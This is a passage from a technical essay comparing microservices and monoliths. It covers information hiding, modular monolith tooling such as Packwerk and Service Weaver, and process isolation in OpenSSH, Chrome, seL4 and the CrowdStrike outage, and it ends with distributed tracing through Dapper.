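None of these teams turned a whole company's software into a monolith. French-Owen told Changelog in 2018 that Segment, which had about 80 people in engineering and ran about 16,000 containers, was by no means abandoning microservices. It was considering a few more mergers, partly because copying data over the network and repeatedly packing and unpacking it cost money. Twilio's *Hardening Segment's Front Door* (2025) covers later work on the software that receives customers' records, which was not part of the 2018 merger. Companies that used Istio could keep their own services unchanged, each with its sidecar.

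Amazon's Werner Vogels responded to the Prime Video debate by pointing out that another Prime Video team had built its live coverage of American football around a distributed workflow. S3 had grown from a few microservices in 2006 to more than 300. An AWS customer story describes a problem with a shared service elsewhere in Prime Video. The service prepared what viewers saw on iPhones, Android phones and Amazon's Fire TV devices, and a bug in one app could affect viewers on the others.

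In All Things Distributed, Vogels suggested considering a merger when a group of services always contributes to the same response, has the same scaling and performance needs, faces the same security threats and belongs to a single team. Segment's services did not meet the first two conditions, because each record went to only a few destinations and the destinations' loads varied enormously. Yet the merger helped partly because of that variation. The single-team condition fits all three cases best, and a single team has little use for independent releases. One team maintained Segment's destinations, one built Prime Video's tool, and one usually ran each installation of Istio, even though several had written it.

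Only the Prime Video team merged its services mainly because of the cost of passing work and data between them. The Segment team wanted to spend less time on maintenance and deliver records promptly, and the Istio team wanted to make its product easier to run. All three teams judged their own success, and teams whose mergers went well are probably the most willing to write about them publicly. Newman said that engineers seldom discuss these reversals in public because others may see them as an admission of error.

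Prime Video and Istio also kept the divisions in their code. Because the parts no longer run as separate services, those divisions now depend on the programming language, the team's tools and the developers' discipline.

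## Keeping modules separate inside one program

Engineers who merge their services can still keep the code divided, as Istio's developers did when they built istiod. Parnas made the classic argument for dividing code in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). His criteria for where to divide it do not depend on how many processes the finished program uses.

### Hiding a decision

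Parnas's example is a program that builds an index. For each line of text, it makes new versions by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. "Old book shop" also becomes "book shop Old" and "shop Old book". The program then prints all the versions in alphabetical order, so a reader can find a line under any of its words.

Parnas expected most programmers to turn each step into a module. One module reads the lines into memory, another lists the shifted versions, a third sorts them, and a fourth prints them. A fifth runs the others in order. They all work directly on shared tables, which pack four characters into each memory cell. If a programmer later stores one character per cell instead, every module has to change.

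In his second design, only one module knows how the program stores the lines, so a change in storage affects only that module. The others call its functions, for example to get the third character of the second word of line five. Parnas called this principle "information hiding". Programmers start by listing the design decisions that are difficult or likely to change, then give each module one decision to hide from the rest. Separate groups can also start work sooner, because they have to agree only on the functions, not on the layout of the tables.

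Parnas pointed out that the two designs could produce identical programs once assembled. The divisions help people write, understand and change the code, but the computer doesn't need them to run it. Information hiding therefore doesn't require a physical boundary. The second design can still run more slowly, because it makes many more function calls. Parnas proposed a tool that would let programmers write ordinary calls and would replace them with the called code wherever that was faster, as many compilers now do.

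If the bookshop's engineers made each step of an order a separate service and let all the services read the same tables, the result would be Parnas's first design running over a network.

### Modular and distributed monoliths

*Modular Monolith* (Su and Li, 2024) says that each module in a modular monolith hides its workings and declares which other modules it depends on. In an unstructured monolith, any code may call any other code, so a developer who changes the postage rules may have to search the whole program for code that relies on the old ones.

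Suppose the bookshop adds gift wrapping, which affects the order, payment and shipping code. In a modular monolith, a developer can change all three modules and release them at once. In a distributed monolith, the teams make the same changes in three programs and must also coordinate the releases, because the old version of the shipping service could not process the new orders.

Writers disagree about whether the modules should share a database. Some of Su and Li's sources expect a single set of tables, while others let each module use its own database. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (Fagbola, 2026) describes a strict form in which each module typically has its own tables.

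### How tools enforce boundaries

The simplest way to enforce boundaries between modules is with the compiler. In Java, code outside a package can't use a class unless the programmer has marked it public. But a large module often spans several packages, and any class they share has to be public, so the rest of the program can use it too.

Spring Modulith, an add-on for the Java framework Spring, fills this gap. By default it treats each package directly below the application's main package as a module. Other modules may use the classes at the top level of that package but not those in its nested packages. A developer adds a test that checks these rules, and the test fails if, say, the shipping module uses an internal class from the payment module. Spring Modulith can also test one module at a time. Su and Li described it as experimental.

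When Shopify, whose software runs online shops, released a checking tool called Packwerk in 2020, it explained that Ruby has few built-in boundaries between modules. Developers first sort their files into packages and declare which packages each one may depend on, without circular dependencies. Packwerk then reads the code without running it and reports each place where a package refers to a class in a package it hasn't declared as a dependency. A team with an old program can record its existing violations in a "todo" file, so Packwerk reports only new ones.

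### What Shopify found

Shopify's main program had over 2.8 million lines of Ruby. The company had sorted thousands of files into a couple of dozen components named after areas of commerce, such as "Delivery" and "Checkouts". Shopify's *A Packwerk Retrospective* (2024) explains why this sorting did not work as the Packwerk team had hoped.

Packwerk originally also checked privacy. Each package had a public folder, and other packages could use only the code in that folder. Developers found privacy easier to understand than dependencies, so they concentrated on it. They moved a lot of poorly documented code into the public folders and paid less attention to whether one package should use another. The team removed the privacy checks in version 3.0.

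The components themselves were a bigger problem, because developers tended to group code by name. For example, they had put the "shop billing settings" in the billing package, but those settings also recorded whether a shop was fraudulent, which the program had to check on every request to a shop. The team eventually moved the settings to the base of the program, where any package could use them. The todo files were also enormous and grew with every new feature.

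To find out whether a package with no violations was independent, the team built one containing only the most basic shared code. When the engineers cleared its last violation, they found that Packwerk did not delete a finished todo file. Nobody had noticed this bug for years, so they were probably the first users to finish one. They then tried to start the program with only this package loaded, and it failed because Packwerk had missed start-up settings and code loaded by other means. Running the package's tests in isolation revealed more hidden dependencies. The work took many months, and some of the changes made the code harder to understand.

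Shopify now uses components mainly to assign code to teams, and divides them into smaller packages according to what the program needs to run. It runs the basic package's tests in isolation to keep new dependencies out. The team had discussed removing Packwerk but still found it useful for protecting the base of the program. Shopify has kept its monolith. *Shopify*, a promotional page by Ruby on Rails, credits the monolith with handling $14.6 billion of sales around Black Friday 2025.

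### Letting software decide which parts run together

Packwerk checks logical boundaries in a program that developers have already decided to run as a single unit. In *Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications* (2023), Ghemawat, Grandl and colleagues at Google proposed letting software decide where each part of a program runs. They argued that microservices mix up two decisions: how to divide the code and where to run it. Developers usually make both early, then write networking code that makes the split hard to undo.

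In their system, the developer writes one program made of components, each with an interface. A tool generates the code for sending calls between components over a network, and the compiler puts everything into one file. Every machine runs the same file, and a manager program, part of what they call the runtime, assigns components to each machine. If the bookshop's order and catalogue components share a process, a request for a price is a function call; otherwise it is an RPC. The runtime could measure which components exchange the most calls and move them together, much as supporters of distributed objects had hoped to do in the 1990s.

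The runtime also updates all components together. It starts a complete new version beside the old one and gradually moves customers across, keeping each request within one version. Ghemawat and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 serious failures during software upgrades, two-thirds of which came from interactions between different versions. Their method prevents direct calls between versions, though they can still affect each other through a shared database.

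The researchers tested a prototype on a demonstration online shop with eleven microservices. To make the comparison fair, they first rewrote the original in a single language, Go. Both versions received 10,000 requests a second and could add copies as needed.

| Arrangement | Processor cores | Median latency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary microservices | 78 | 5.47 ms |
| Prototype, every component in a separate process | 28 | 2.66 ms |
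| Prototype, all eleven components in one process | 9 | 0.38 ms |

The paper's result of up to 15 times lower latency and 9 times lower cost applies only to the last row. The prototype's more efficient messages saved 50 of the 69 cores, before any components shared a process. Those messages can leave out the labels that normally identify each piece of data, because sender and receiver always run the same version. To get this saving, teams therefore also have to give up releasing services independently.

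Since the merged program took only 0.38 ms per request, nearly all the time in the original was spent on communication. An application that does more work per request would gain less from merging. The researchers also chose both placements themselves, so the test doesn't show whether a runtime can find a good arrangement between the two extremes.

muratbuffalo (2023), in *Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications*, a blog review with the same title as the paper, was sceptical: "we have been burned by ambitious attempts like this many times before". Waldo and colleagues' objection to treating remote calls like local ones applies here too, and Ghemawat and colleagues accept that developers still have to allow for components that fail or respond slowly.

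Google released Service Weaver as open-source software in March 2023 (*Introducing Service Weaver*, 2023). Its developers later announced that from 5 December 2024 they would make only critical changes, and would stop making those after six months. They said the project "did not see much direct use" because companies had to rewrite large parts of their applications to adopt it. The prototype's speed did not overcome this compatibility problem, which had also held back microkernels.

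### Who uses modular monoliths

Su and Li searched Google for practitioners' writing on the subject and kept 64 of 140 results. The number rose sharply in 2023, which they took as a sign of growing interest. But one of their search terms was "Service Weaver", so part of the increase probably reflects Google's announcement of it.

Frameworks for keeping modules separate inside one program include Service Weaver, Spring Modulith and Light-hybrid-4j. Light-hybrid-4j compiles each service into its own file, and a server loads all the files in a folder into one process. If one service gets busy, the team can move its file to a separate container.

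They also found four organisations that had chosen a modular monolith over microservices, none of which used any of the three frameworks. One was Shopify. Another was Appsmith, whose customers install its software themselves and want a simple installation. A casino team at PlayTech considered services unnecessary work for a single team. The payroll company Gusto was building a time-tracking feature and thought a badly placed boundary would be much harder to correct between services than between modules. Four cases from blog posts and similar sources can't show how common the style is or how often it fails.

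### What each kind of boundary costs

The modular monolith is often recommended as a first step towards services. Faustino, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022) measured this step and the next in *Stepwise Migration of a Monolith to a Microservices Architecture*. Their program, about 26,000 lines of Java, was a digital archive that lets readers browse fragments of a book and assemble their own editions. They divided it into five modules, then turned the modules into services.

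Most of the difficult work came in the first step. The program had 71 kinds of record, such as fragments and users, with many direct links between them. To separate the modules, the researchers changed 43 of these kinds of record and replaced links that crossed a module boundary with identification numbers. The second step required changes to at least 83 per cent of the functions in each service's interface, but most of the changes were simple and repetitive. The services also needed separate databases, which could briefly hold inconsistent data after a deletion. Faustino and colleagues counted changes to the code, not working hours, so their figures give only a rough idea of the effort.

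They then timed four tasks with 720 fragments in the archive, running each task 50 times in a row:

| Task | Original monolith | Modular monolith | Microservices |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the book's sources | 61 ms | 629 ms | 4,317 ms |
| List all fragments | 350 ms | 1,095 ms | 5,715 ms |
| View one interpretation of a fragment | 25 ms | 37 ms | 140 ms |
| Order fragments by similarity | 3,801 ms | 12,295 ms | 11,444 ms |

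Listing the sources took ten times as long in the modular monolith as in the original, even though every call stayed in one process. In the original, any code could follow a link straight to a record. In the modular version, the text module copied its records into new objects for other modules, so that those modules wouldn't depend on its internal structure. With only 100 fragments, there was much less to copy, and two of the four tasks were faster in the modular monolith than in the original because of a new database index. HongMeng's engineers had found a similar overhead when two services kept separate records of the same data.

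Turning the modules into services made three of the four tasks several times slower still. Packing and unpacking data took 82 per cent of the time spent listing the sources. The fourth task, ordering the fragments, ran slightly faster with services, because it involves a lot of computation and the researchers had added two caches.

This was one program on one machine, and its original code relied on many small interactions between objects, which add especially high overhead when the objects are separated. The ratios may be very different elsewhere. But the results show that a logical boundary can slow a program down considerably if a lot of data crosses it.

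### Which benefits survive in one process

Su and Li report that Google presented Service Weaver as "the best of both worlds". Letting developers write modules once and choose later where to run them could settle the argument between monoliths and microservices more fully for some benefits than for others.

Modules in a single process can hide their data from one another and be easy to replace, as in Parnas's index program. If they share a database, they can also group their changes into one transaction, an advantage they lose when split into services.

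Modules inside one program can't be released independently. Neither can Service Weaver components, even when they run on different machines, because they all change version together. This may not matter to a single team. In *An Empirical Study of Architecting for Continuous Delivery and Deployment* (2018), one practitioner described single teams that released modular software extremely fast without splitting it into separate programs. Ghemawat and colleagues concede that separate programs may be necessary when an application outgrows one team or when its parts need different release schedules.

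The modules of a single process also have to scale together, which can be an advantage. Fagbola compared two versions of a banking platform, built from the same code and run in an imitation of Amazon's cloud. One ran as nine programs, and the other combined them into three, with five services sharing a process. With 32 simultaneous clients, the combined version handled 2.3 times as many read requests a second and used less than half the memory at its peak. In the nine-program version, the accounts service was limited to a quarter of a processor while other services had capacity to spare. Combining them let it use that capacity, much as Segment's shared pool of workers had done. The estimated saving in computing charges was smaller, at 11 to 24 per cent.

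Faults are harder to isolate inside one program. When Fagbola killed the program that posts transactions in the split version, the accounts and users services kept working. In the combined version, all five modules went down for about 17 seconds. But posting took 58 seconds to recover in the split version, longer than in the combined version, where the restarting program had a whole processor to use. A second copy of the combined program would remove most of its disadvantage when a machine fails, but might not help if the same bug crashed both copies. Modules that share memory are also less securely separated from each other.

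Teams also lose some technical freedom. Service Weaver supported only Go, and Fagbola's five modules had to use the same version of each library they shared. Service Weaver can restore separate scaling and some fault isolation by moving components into different processes, but then calls between them again take longer and can fail. Someone, or the runtime, still has to decide which components to separate, though Service Weaver makes that decision easier to change later.

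### Whether boundaries erode without a network

Lewis and Fowler reported a belief that boundaries decay faster inside a monolith, and Shopify's growing todo files fit it. Test Double notes in its report of a conference talk that a long list can also discourage people from fixing anything, because one more error hardly seems to matter.

But Shopify's developers were often crossing boundaries that the company later decided were in the wrong place, so the growth of the files doesn't show that well-chosen boundaries weaken over time. At the base of the program, the team had a boundary it believed in and tests that enforced it, and it expected that boundary to last.

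Automatic checks miss some faults too. Fagbola deliberately introduced 16 faults into the combined banking platform, and its own checks caught ten. They missed six, including the removal of a permission filter, which let a user with no role read restricted data. Tests of the running program caught that fault and four others, but neither the checks nor the tests caught the last one. Because Fagbola chose the faults, these numbers don't predict how many real mistakes such checks would catch.

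Putting a network between modules makes the boundary harder to ignore, but it can also make a bad boundary harder to change. Ghemawat and colleagues observe that once other services rely on an interface, developers hesitate to change it and instead add new interfaces on top of it. Shopify corrected its mistake about billing settings by moving code within one program. If billing had been a separate service, the engineers would probably have had to move its data and change every service that used it.

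## Isolation and blast radius as reasons to stay split

Tools such as Packwerk warn developers who cross a boundary in the code by mistake. They can't stop an intruder who has taken over the running program, or a bug that overwrites another module's memory. Engineers who worry about either often keep parts of a system in separate processes, even when merging them would save time and memory.

### What a process boundary enforces

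Under least privilege, each part of a system has only the permissions its job requires. The bookshop's shipping code, for example, needs addresses but not card numbers. Least privilege and fault isolation both reduce the blast radius, which is how much of a system one fault or break-in can damage.

In a modular monolith, the compiler rejects code in the shipping module that reads the payment module's private card records. But when the program runs, all its modules share the same memory and permissions. If an attacker enters a delivery address longer than the space reserved for it, and the shipping module doesn't check the length, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. In the worst case, the attacker can choose the excess so that the processor runs the attacker's own instructions. Those instructions can read the card records, because only the compiler enforced the restriction.

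If the shipping code has its own process, the same attack achieves less. The operating system keeps a table for each process of the memory it may use, and the processor checks every access against that table. The card records aren't in the shipping process's table, so the attacker's instructions can't reach them. The process can open files only through the kernel, which checks its permissions. The attacker can do anything the shipping process is allowed to do, but needs a second flaw, in the kernel or in another service, to do more.

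### OpenSSH: a small program with full privileges

Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to computers over a network. Its server needs superuser privileges, which allow almost anything on a Unix system, because it has to check passwords and start sessions for any user. It also has to process messages from anyone who connects, before verifying their identity. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) warned in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* that a single programming error in such a service could let a remote attacker become superuser.

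The server is split into two processes. One has no special privileges and handles the network messages, which takes most of the complicated code. The other, the monitor, keeps the superuser privileges and performs only the few operations that need them. When someone enters a password, the unprivileged process passes it to the monitor, which checks it and replies.

According to OpenSSH's notes, the unprivileged process runs under an account that no other program should use, and until the user has logged in, it can access only an empty folder in the file system. An attacker who takes over the process before then finds no files to steal. A flaw in the monitor could still give the attacker control of the whole machine, but the monitor contains much less code that has to be correct.

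Provos and colleagues reported that the split prevented known vulnerabilities in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some discovered only after they built it. The split adds a few messages to each login, which hardly matters because people log in once and then work for minutes or hours. OpenSSH's developers turned it on by default and later made it mandatory.

### Chrome: a process for every site

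A browser has a harder job because it runs code from many websites at once. Around 2009, several browsers moved to a design with one privileged browser process and multiple renderer processes. A renderer turns a site's code into a visible page and has too few permissions for a malicious page to easily install software. But one renderer could hold pages from several sites. If an attacker's page displayed a bank's page in a frame, both were in the same memory, and only checks in the browser's code kept the attacker's script from reading the bank's page.

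The Spectre attacks, which became public in January 2018, can get around such checks. A processor often reaches a check, such as whether a script may read a certain piece of data, before it has the information needed to complete it. To save time, the processor guesses the result and carries on, then discards the work if the guess was wrong. In a Spectre attack, a script causes the processor to guess that a forbidden read is allowed. The processor reads a secret byte and uses its value to choose which of 256 memory locations to fetch. It then discards the result, but the data it fetched from that location stays in its cache. The script times a read of each location, and the fastest one reveals the byte.

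The attack needs no bug in the browser. In *Site Isolation*, Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) thought processor designers were unlikely to give up this kind of guessing, because it makes programs so much faster. Browser makers reduced the precision of their clocks to make the reads harder for scripts to time, but this didn't stop every variant of the attack.

Google's engineers had already been working on a stronger boundary, Site Isolation, originally to protect users from bugs in the renderer. Each renderer process holds pages from only one site, so its memory contains no other site's pages for a Spectre attack to read. Reis (2018) announced in *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome* that Site Isolation had been turned on in Chrome 67 for desktop computers.

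A page with frames from four other sites now needs five renderer processes instead of one. Reis and colleagues measured 9 to 13 per cent more memory use in practice, and pages took less than 2.25 per cent longer to load. They limited the overhead partly by letting frames from the same site share a process, even across tabs, so a frame that crashes can also crash others from its site. Chrome also keeps a spare process ready for the next site. On Android, Chrome isolated only the sites that users log in to, according to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*.

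The programming took far more effort than one would guess from these percentages. Over five years, about 350 people changed or added some 450,000 lines of code. Even searching for a word on a page became complicated, because the browser process had to collect results from several renderers without revealing to one site whether the word appeared on another. Firefox's developers later built their own version. The Hacker News (2021) quotes Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze as saying that only the operating system's separation of processes could provide the memory protection needed against Spectre-like attacks.

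### More boundaries, more messages to check

One objection to splitting a program is that every boundary needs an interface, which attackers can search for mistakes. In Chrome, an attacker who has taken over a renderer can send the browser process a forged message that impersonates a bank's site and requests its cookies (the small files that keep users logged in). The browser process therefore records which site each renderer belongs to. If a renderer asks for another site's data, the browser process can refuse and shut the renderer down.

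An attacker can also try to bring the data into its own process. Web pages may include pictures from other sites, so a malicious page can request the bank's account data as if it were a picture. The browser can't display it, but the data is now in the attacker's process, where a Spectre attack can read it. Chrome now tries to recognise such data and block it before it reaches the renderer. It lets doubtful cases through because many sites label their files incorrectly and stricter blocking would break them.

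These defences have had flaws. In the months after the launch, Reis and colleagues recorded 14 bugs that let attackers steal pictures or other media, which Site Isolation doesn't protect, and five that leaked information between processes through timing. Attackers could also force two sites into one process. PortSwigger's *Confining untrustworthy code* quotes Oskov on fixes for bypasses in several features, including payment handling.

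Even so, the boundary seems to have removed more risk than it added. From 2014 to 2018, Chrome's developers received reports of 94 bugs that let one site read another's pages, a type that Site Isolation blocks by design. Reports of bugs that bypassed the rules between sites fell from nine in the six months before the launch to two in the six months after. The numbers are small, and some researchers may have stopped looking for bugs that had become less valuable. Site Isolation depends on the operating system to keep processes apart, so a flaw in the kernel or the processor can still defeat it.

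### Linux's critical vulnerabilities

Microkernels apply the same idea to the operating system. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) examines how much this would have helped Linux. It takes all 115 Linux vulnerabilities with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10 in a public database as of late 2017, and considers what an attacker could have done with each if the affected service had run outside the kernel, on a microkernel such as seL4.

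They imagined a security-critical application that had no bugs and needed the network, stored files and a display. Two of the researchers rated each vulnerability separately, and the third decided where they disagreed. They assumed the worst about each one, so if its description mentioned that an attacker might be able to run code, they took it that the attacker could. Three of the vulnerabilities had too little information to classify, which left 112:

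| Effect of the microkernel design on the application | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | 33 | 29% |
| No harm, provided the kernel has a proof of correctness | 12 | 11% |
| One service stops working | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker can still read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

One of the 33 was in a driver for wireless accessories. A specially made network packet could make the driver copy far too much data into memory, which in Linux could crash the kernel or give the attacker full control. If the driver ran as a separate process, it could do little except communicate with the Wi-Fi service, so the application would be safe.

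The five that did not improve included a flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to a shared set of wires inside the phone, and anyone with that access could also replace the software that starts the phone and so take control before the kernel was running. Putting the driver in its own process doesn't help when the permission it needs is enough to take over the machine.

Biggs and colleagues concluded that 96 per cent of the vulnerabilities would no longer be critical. This figure includes the 38 per cent that would still let an attacker read or change data, so the 40 per cent that would do no harm better measures how many attacks the design would stop completely. They put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points.

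The study also has limits that this margin doesn't cover. The system was hypothetical, since nobody had built an operating system on seL4 with everything Linux offers. Its application took precautions that most current programs don't, such as encrypting files so that the file system couldn't read them. The researchers considered how Linux's bugs would behave in the new design but could not count the bugs that the design's many new interfaces might introduce. Real products may have fewer boundaries. For example, HongMeng's engineers merged the file system and the memory manager on phones. The researchers also had an interest in the outcome, because Heiser is one of seL4's creators.

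### What the seL4 proof covers

A microkernel has far less privileged code than Linux, but that code can still contain bugs. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems based on microkernels. The study therefore had a separate category for kernels with a proof.

The seL4 proof shows mathematically that the kernel's code never behaves in a way its specification doesn't allow. The specification describes precisely what the kernel should do in response to every request. The proof rules out errors such as writing past the end of a reserved piece of memory. Further proofs show that the kernel enforces the permissions it has been given, so one process can't read or change another's data without permission.

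The proof assumes that the hardware works as its designers describe, and the touchscreen flaw shows how an attacker can break that assumption. The original version, from 2009, also assumed that the compiler and a small amount of low-level code were correct. The proof covers only the kernel. A faulty file system running on seL4 can still lose files, and if a designer gives the shipping process permission to read card numbers, the kernel will correctly allow it.

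Such proofs are practical only for small programs. In *Microkernels really do improve security* (microkerneldude, 2018), Heiser put the original seL4 proof at about 12 person-years and said that the effort grows with the square of the code's length. The kernel has about 9,000 lines and Linux had 26 million, roughly 2,900 times as many, so his rule, taken literally, would give about 100 million person-years for Linux. Nobody has tested the rule anywhere near that size, but it shows why he called verifying Linux "completely out of the question".

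### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, watches for signs of an attack, and part of it ran as a driver in the Windows kernel. The driver regularly received files from CrowdStrike that described new kinds of suspicious behaviour.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of file that could specify patterns for 21 values, when the driver's code supplied only 20. Earlier files and CrowdStrike's test files accepted anything for the 21st value, so the driver never read it. On 19 July, a new file specified a particular pattern for that value. The driver then read past the end of its list into invalid memory, which caused a fault.

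If an ordinary program does this, Windows closes only that program, but the same fault in the kernel stops the whole computer. Falcon's driver also loaded as the computer started, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft had certified the driver, but the new file counted as data, so CrowdStrike could send it out without another certification.

According to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026), Microsoft estimated that the 2024 CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Many belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. CIO Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

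Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) lists several reasons security companies put code in the kernel. A kernel driver can monitor everything that happens on the computer, including attacks that begin before ordinary programs start. It can examine heavy network traffic quickly, and it is difficult to switch off, even for an intruder with an administrator's permissions. But a mistake in the driver can crash the whole machine. Microsoft made a similar choice in its own software when it moved graphics code into the kernel for speed in 1996, though it has since moved the code that reads font files out.

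### Moving security software out of the Windows kernel

Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes a meeting that September where Microsoft and security vendors discussed safer ways to release updates. Microsoft also began building a way for security products to work outside the kernel. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) promised selected vendors an early version in July 2025, and its *What's next* (2026) announced on 17 November that the finished platform was available on Windows 11.

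With this platform, Microsoft's own code monitors the operating system, and the security product runs as an ordinary process. When a program tries to open a file, Windows can notify the security product, which can block the action. The first version covers files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the system's internal objects. If a product or one of its rules causes trouble when the computer starts, Windows has ways to recover.

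Specialists who spoke to CIO Dive before the release doubted that security products could leave the kernel completely. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows expert, said that software outside the kernel was notified of a new process only after it had started, which might be too late to stop it. The new platform lets products block some actions from outside the kernel, which addresses at least part of this objection. Two other concerns were that requests to Windows take longer from outside the kernel, and that malware can attack a security product more easily when both have the same privileges. Neither concern will be settled until independent testers can compare finished products.

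Eight vendors, including Microsoft, have announced products that will use the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos planned theirs for the last quarter of 2026, and the others for the first half of 2027. CrowdStrike said the platform would "augment" Falcon's protection in the kernel, so it apparently doesn't intend to remove its driver yet. CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* described the platform as optional during its development. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* reports that Microsoft still hasn't banned security drivers from the kernel in general.

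IlSoftware.it also notes that a security product outside the kernel can still freeze, slow the computer down or apply the wrong rules. Products from different companies will increasingly depend on the same Microsoft component. A fault there could affect all of them, although Microsoft will have one shared component to test instead of a separate driver from each vendor.

### Cells: dividing customers instead of functions

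If Falcon had run outside the kernel, the faulty file would have done less damage to each computer, but it would still have reached the same computers. They were separate machines, often with different owners, and they failed together because they all received the same file. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files in stages, starting with a small group of computers and running checks before each larger release.

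Some operators of large cloud services build in this kind of division by running many complete copies of the service, called cells, and assigning each customer to one. Suppose the bookshop has a million customers and 20 cells. Each cell serves 50,000 customers and has its own catalogue, payment and shipping code, and its own database. A small router directs each request to the right cell. If the engineers release a new version to one cell first and it is faulty, the fault affects 5 per cent of customers. If the shop instead had a single payment service for everyone, a fault in it would stop all customers from paying.

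Each cell can be a monolith, so a team can merge its services and still limit the blast radius of a bad release if it runs several cells and updates them one at a time. But an intruder who breaks into a monolithic cell can reach everything in it, including the card numbers of its 50,000 customers.

Cells keep outages from hitting every customer at once, but on their own they don't reduce the average customer's downtime. If each cell is down for 43 minutes a month, each customer is without the shop for 43 minutes, the same as with one large system of equal reliability. Cells also need more spare machines. A single system with 100 machines might keep five in reserve, while 20 cells with five machines each would need 20 spares for each cell to have one.

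Some data is hard to divide. If the warehouse has one copy of a book left, two cells could both sell it. The engineers can give each cell its own share of the stock, but one cell may then sell out while another still has copies. They can instead let all the cells use one stock database, whose failure can stop every cell from taking orders.

### When separate parts fail together

Parts that share something can fail together even when they run on different machines. If two copies of a service are each down 0.1 per cent of the time and fail independently, both are down at once a millionth of the time. But if a tenth of each copy's downtime comes from something they share, such as a login service, both are down at least one ten-thousandth of the time, or 100 times as much.

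Shared credentials weaken protection against break-ins in a similar way. Suppose the bookshop's engineers give every service the same database password because one password is easier to manage. An intruder who takes over the shipping service can then use that password to read the card numbers, almost as easily as in a monolith. The shop still sends messages between its services but gets little security from the split.

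Separation therefore protects a system only if its parts hold different permissions and can fail independently. Different permissions limit what an intruder can reach, and independent failure keeps a crash or a bad update from spreading. A system may meet only one of these conditions. Segment's separate services stopped a crash at one destination from affecting the others, and the company gave up that protection when it merged them. Istio's components had such similar permissions that merging them cost little security. But if OpenSSH's developers merged its two processes, code that reads messages from strangers would again run with full control of the machine.

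## Whether split systems are easier to understand and inspect

OpenSSH's developers kept the privileged part of their server small so that less code had to be correct. A small program is also quicker to read, so splitting a large program into small services can make a single part easier to understand. But it can also make it harder for developers to predict how the whole system will respond to a change, or to reconstruct what happened in a particular case.

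### One failed order

Suppose the bookshop now has six services: order, catalogue, shipping, payment, fraud check and email. A customer complains that the shop cancelled her order but charged her card anyway.

The order service had requested the postage from the shipping service and a reservation of the book from the catalogue service. It then requested a card charge from the payment service. The payment service first sent the order to the fraud check, which usually takes half a second but took 2.4 seconds that day. The order service waits only two seconds for a payment. When no reply came, it signalled the catalogue service to release the book and the email service to send the customer an apology, but the payment service charged her card less than a second later.

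A new developer might read the whole fraud-check program in an afternoon and find nothing wrong with it, because it returned the right answer. Information hiding makes this kind of reading possible, and a modular monolith can also be read this way.

Predicting the failure would have been harder. If the fraud team had just added a slower test, it could have foreseen the result only by knowing that the order service calls the payment service and stops waiting after two seconds. That limit is in a program the team doesn't maintain or call. In a monolith, the ordering code would normally wait for the payment code to finish, so this fault wouldn't arise. But a monolith that stopped waiting for the bank could fail in a similar way.

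To reconstruct what happened to an order that passed through six services, an engineer has to find out which copy of each service handled it, then match records from six logs whose timestamps may disagree. A monolith can keep one log, and when it crashes it can usually list the chain of function calls that led to the crash.

### How distributed tracing works

Distributed tracing automates this matching. Google's tracing system, Dapper, built on earlier research systems and became the model for many later tools. When Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010) described it in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, it had been in use for over two years and ran on nearly every Google server.

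When a request arrives, Dapper gives it a random number as a trace identifier. Each piece of work, usually one RPC, is a "span" with a name, a start and end time, its own identifier and the identifier of its parent, the span that caused it. The RPC library adds the trace and span identifiers to every later call made for that request. Nearly all Google programs used the same library, so most developers didn't have to write any tracing code.

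Each machine writes its spans to a local file, and a background program copies them to a central store. Software there gathers the spans with the same trace identifier and links each to its parent to form a tree. The software can partly correct for clocks that disagree, since a request can't arrive before the caller has sent it.

A trace of the failed order might look like this:

| Span | Parent | Start | End |
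|---|---|---|---|
| Order: place order | none | 0 ms | 2,090 ms |
| Shipping: quote postage | place order | 5 ms | 15 ms |
| Catalogue: reserve book | place order | 20 ms | 30 ms |
| Payment: charge card | place order | 40 ms | 2,900 ms |
| Fraud check: assess order | charge card | 50 ms | 2,450 ms |
| Catalogue: release book | place order | 2,045 ms | 2,055 ms |
| Email: send apology | place order | 2,060 ms | 2,080 ms |

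The engineer can see from the trace that the payment service was still working after the order service had released the book, and that the fraud check took most of the time. Without traces, people often look for the cause of a delay in the wrong place. According to Sigelman and colleagues, even Google's most experienced engineers routinely guessed wrong about why a large system was slow. One team that built software to review advertisements estimated that data from Dapper, Google's tracing system, had helped it cut response times about a hundredfold.

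### What traces miss

Dapper usually recorded only a sample of requests. Recording every request made Google's web search 16 per cent slower on average, while recording one in 1,024 had no measurable effect. The first version used that rate everywhere. Sampling at that rate works well for finding a problem that affects thousands of requests, but it would almost certainly have missed this customer's order. Google was moving to a system that would sample a larger share of requests where traffic was light, and a service that handles a few dozen requests a second can record them all.

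For privacy reasons, Dapper stored the names of operations but not the contents of messages. The bookshop's trace would show that the payment service charged a card, but not the amount, unless the developers had chosen to record it.

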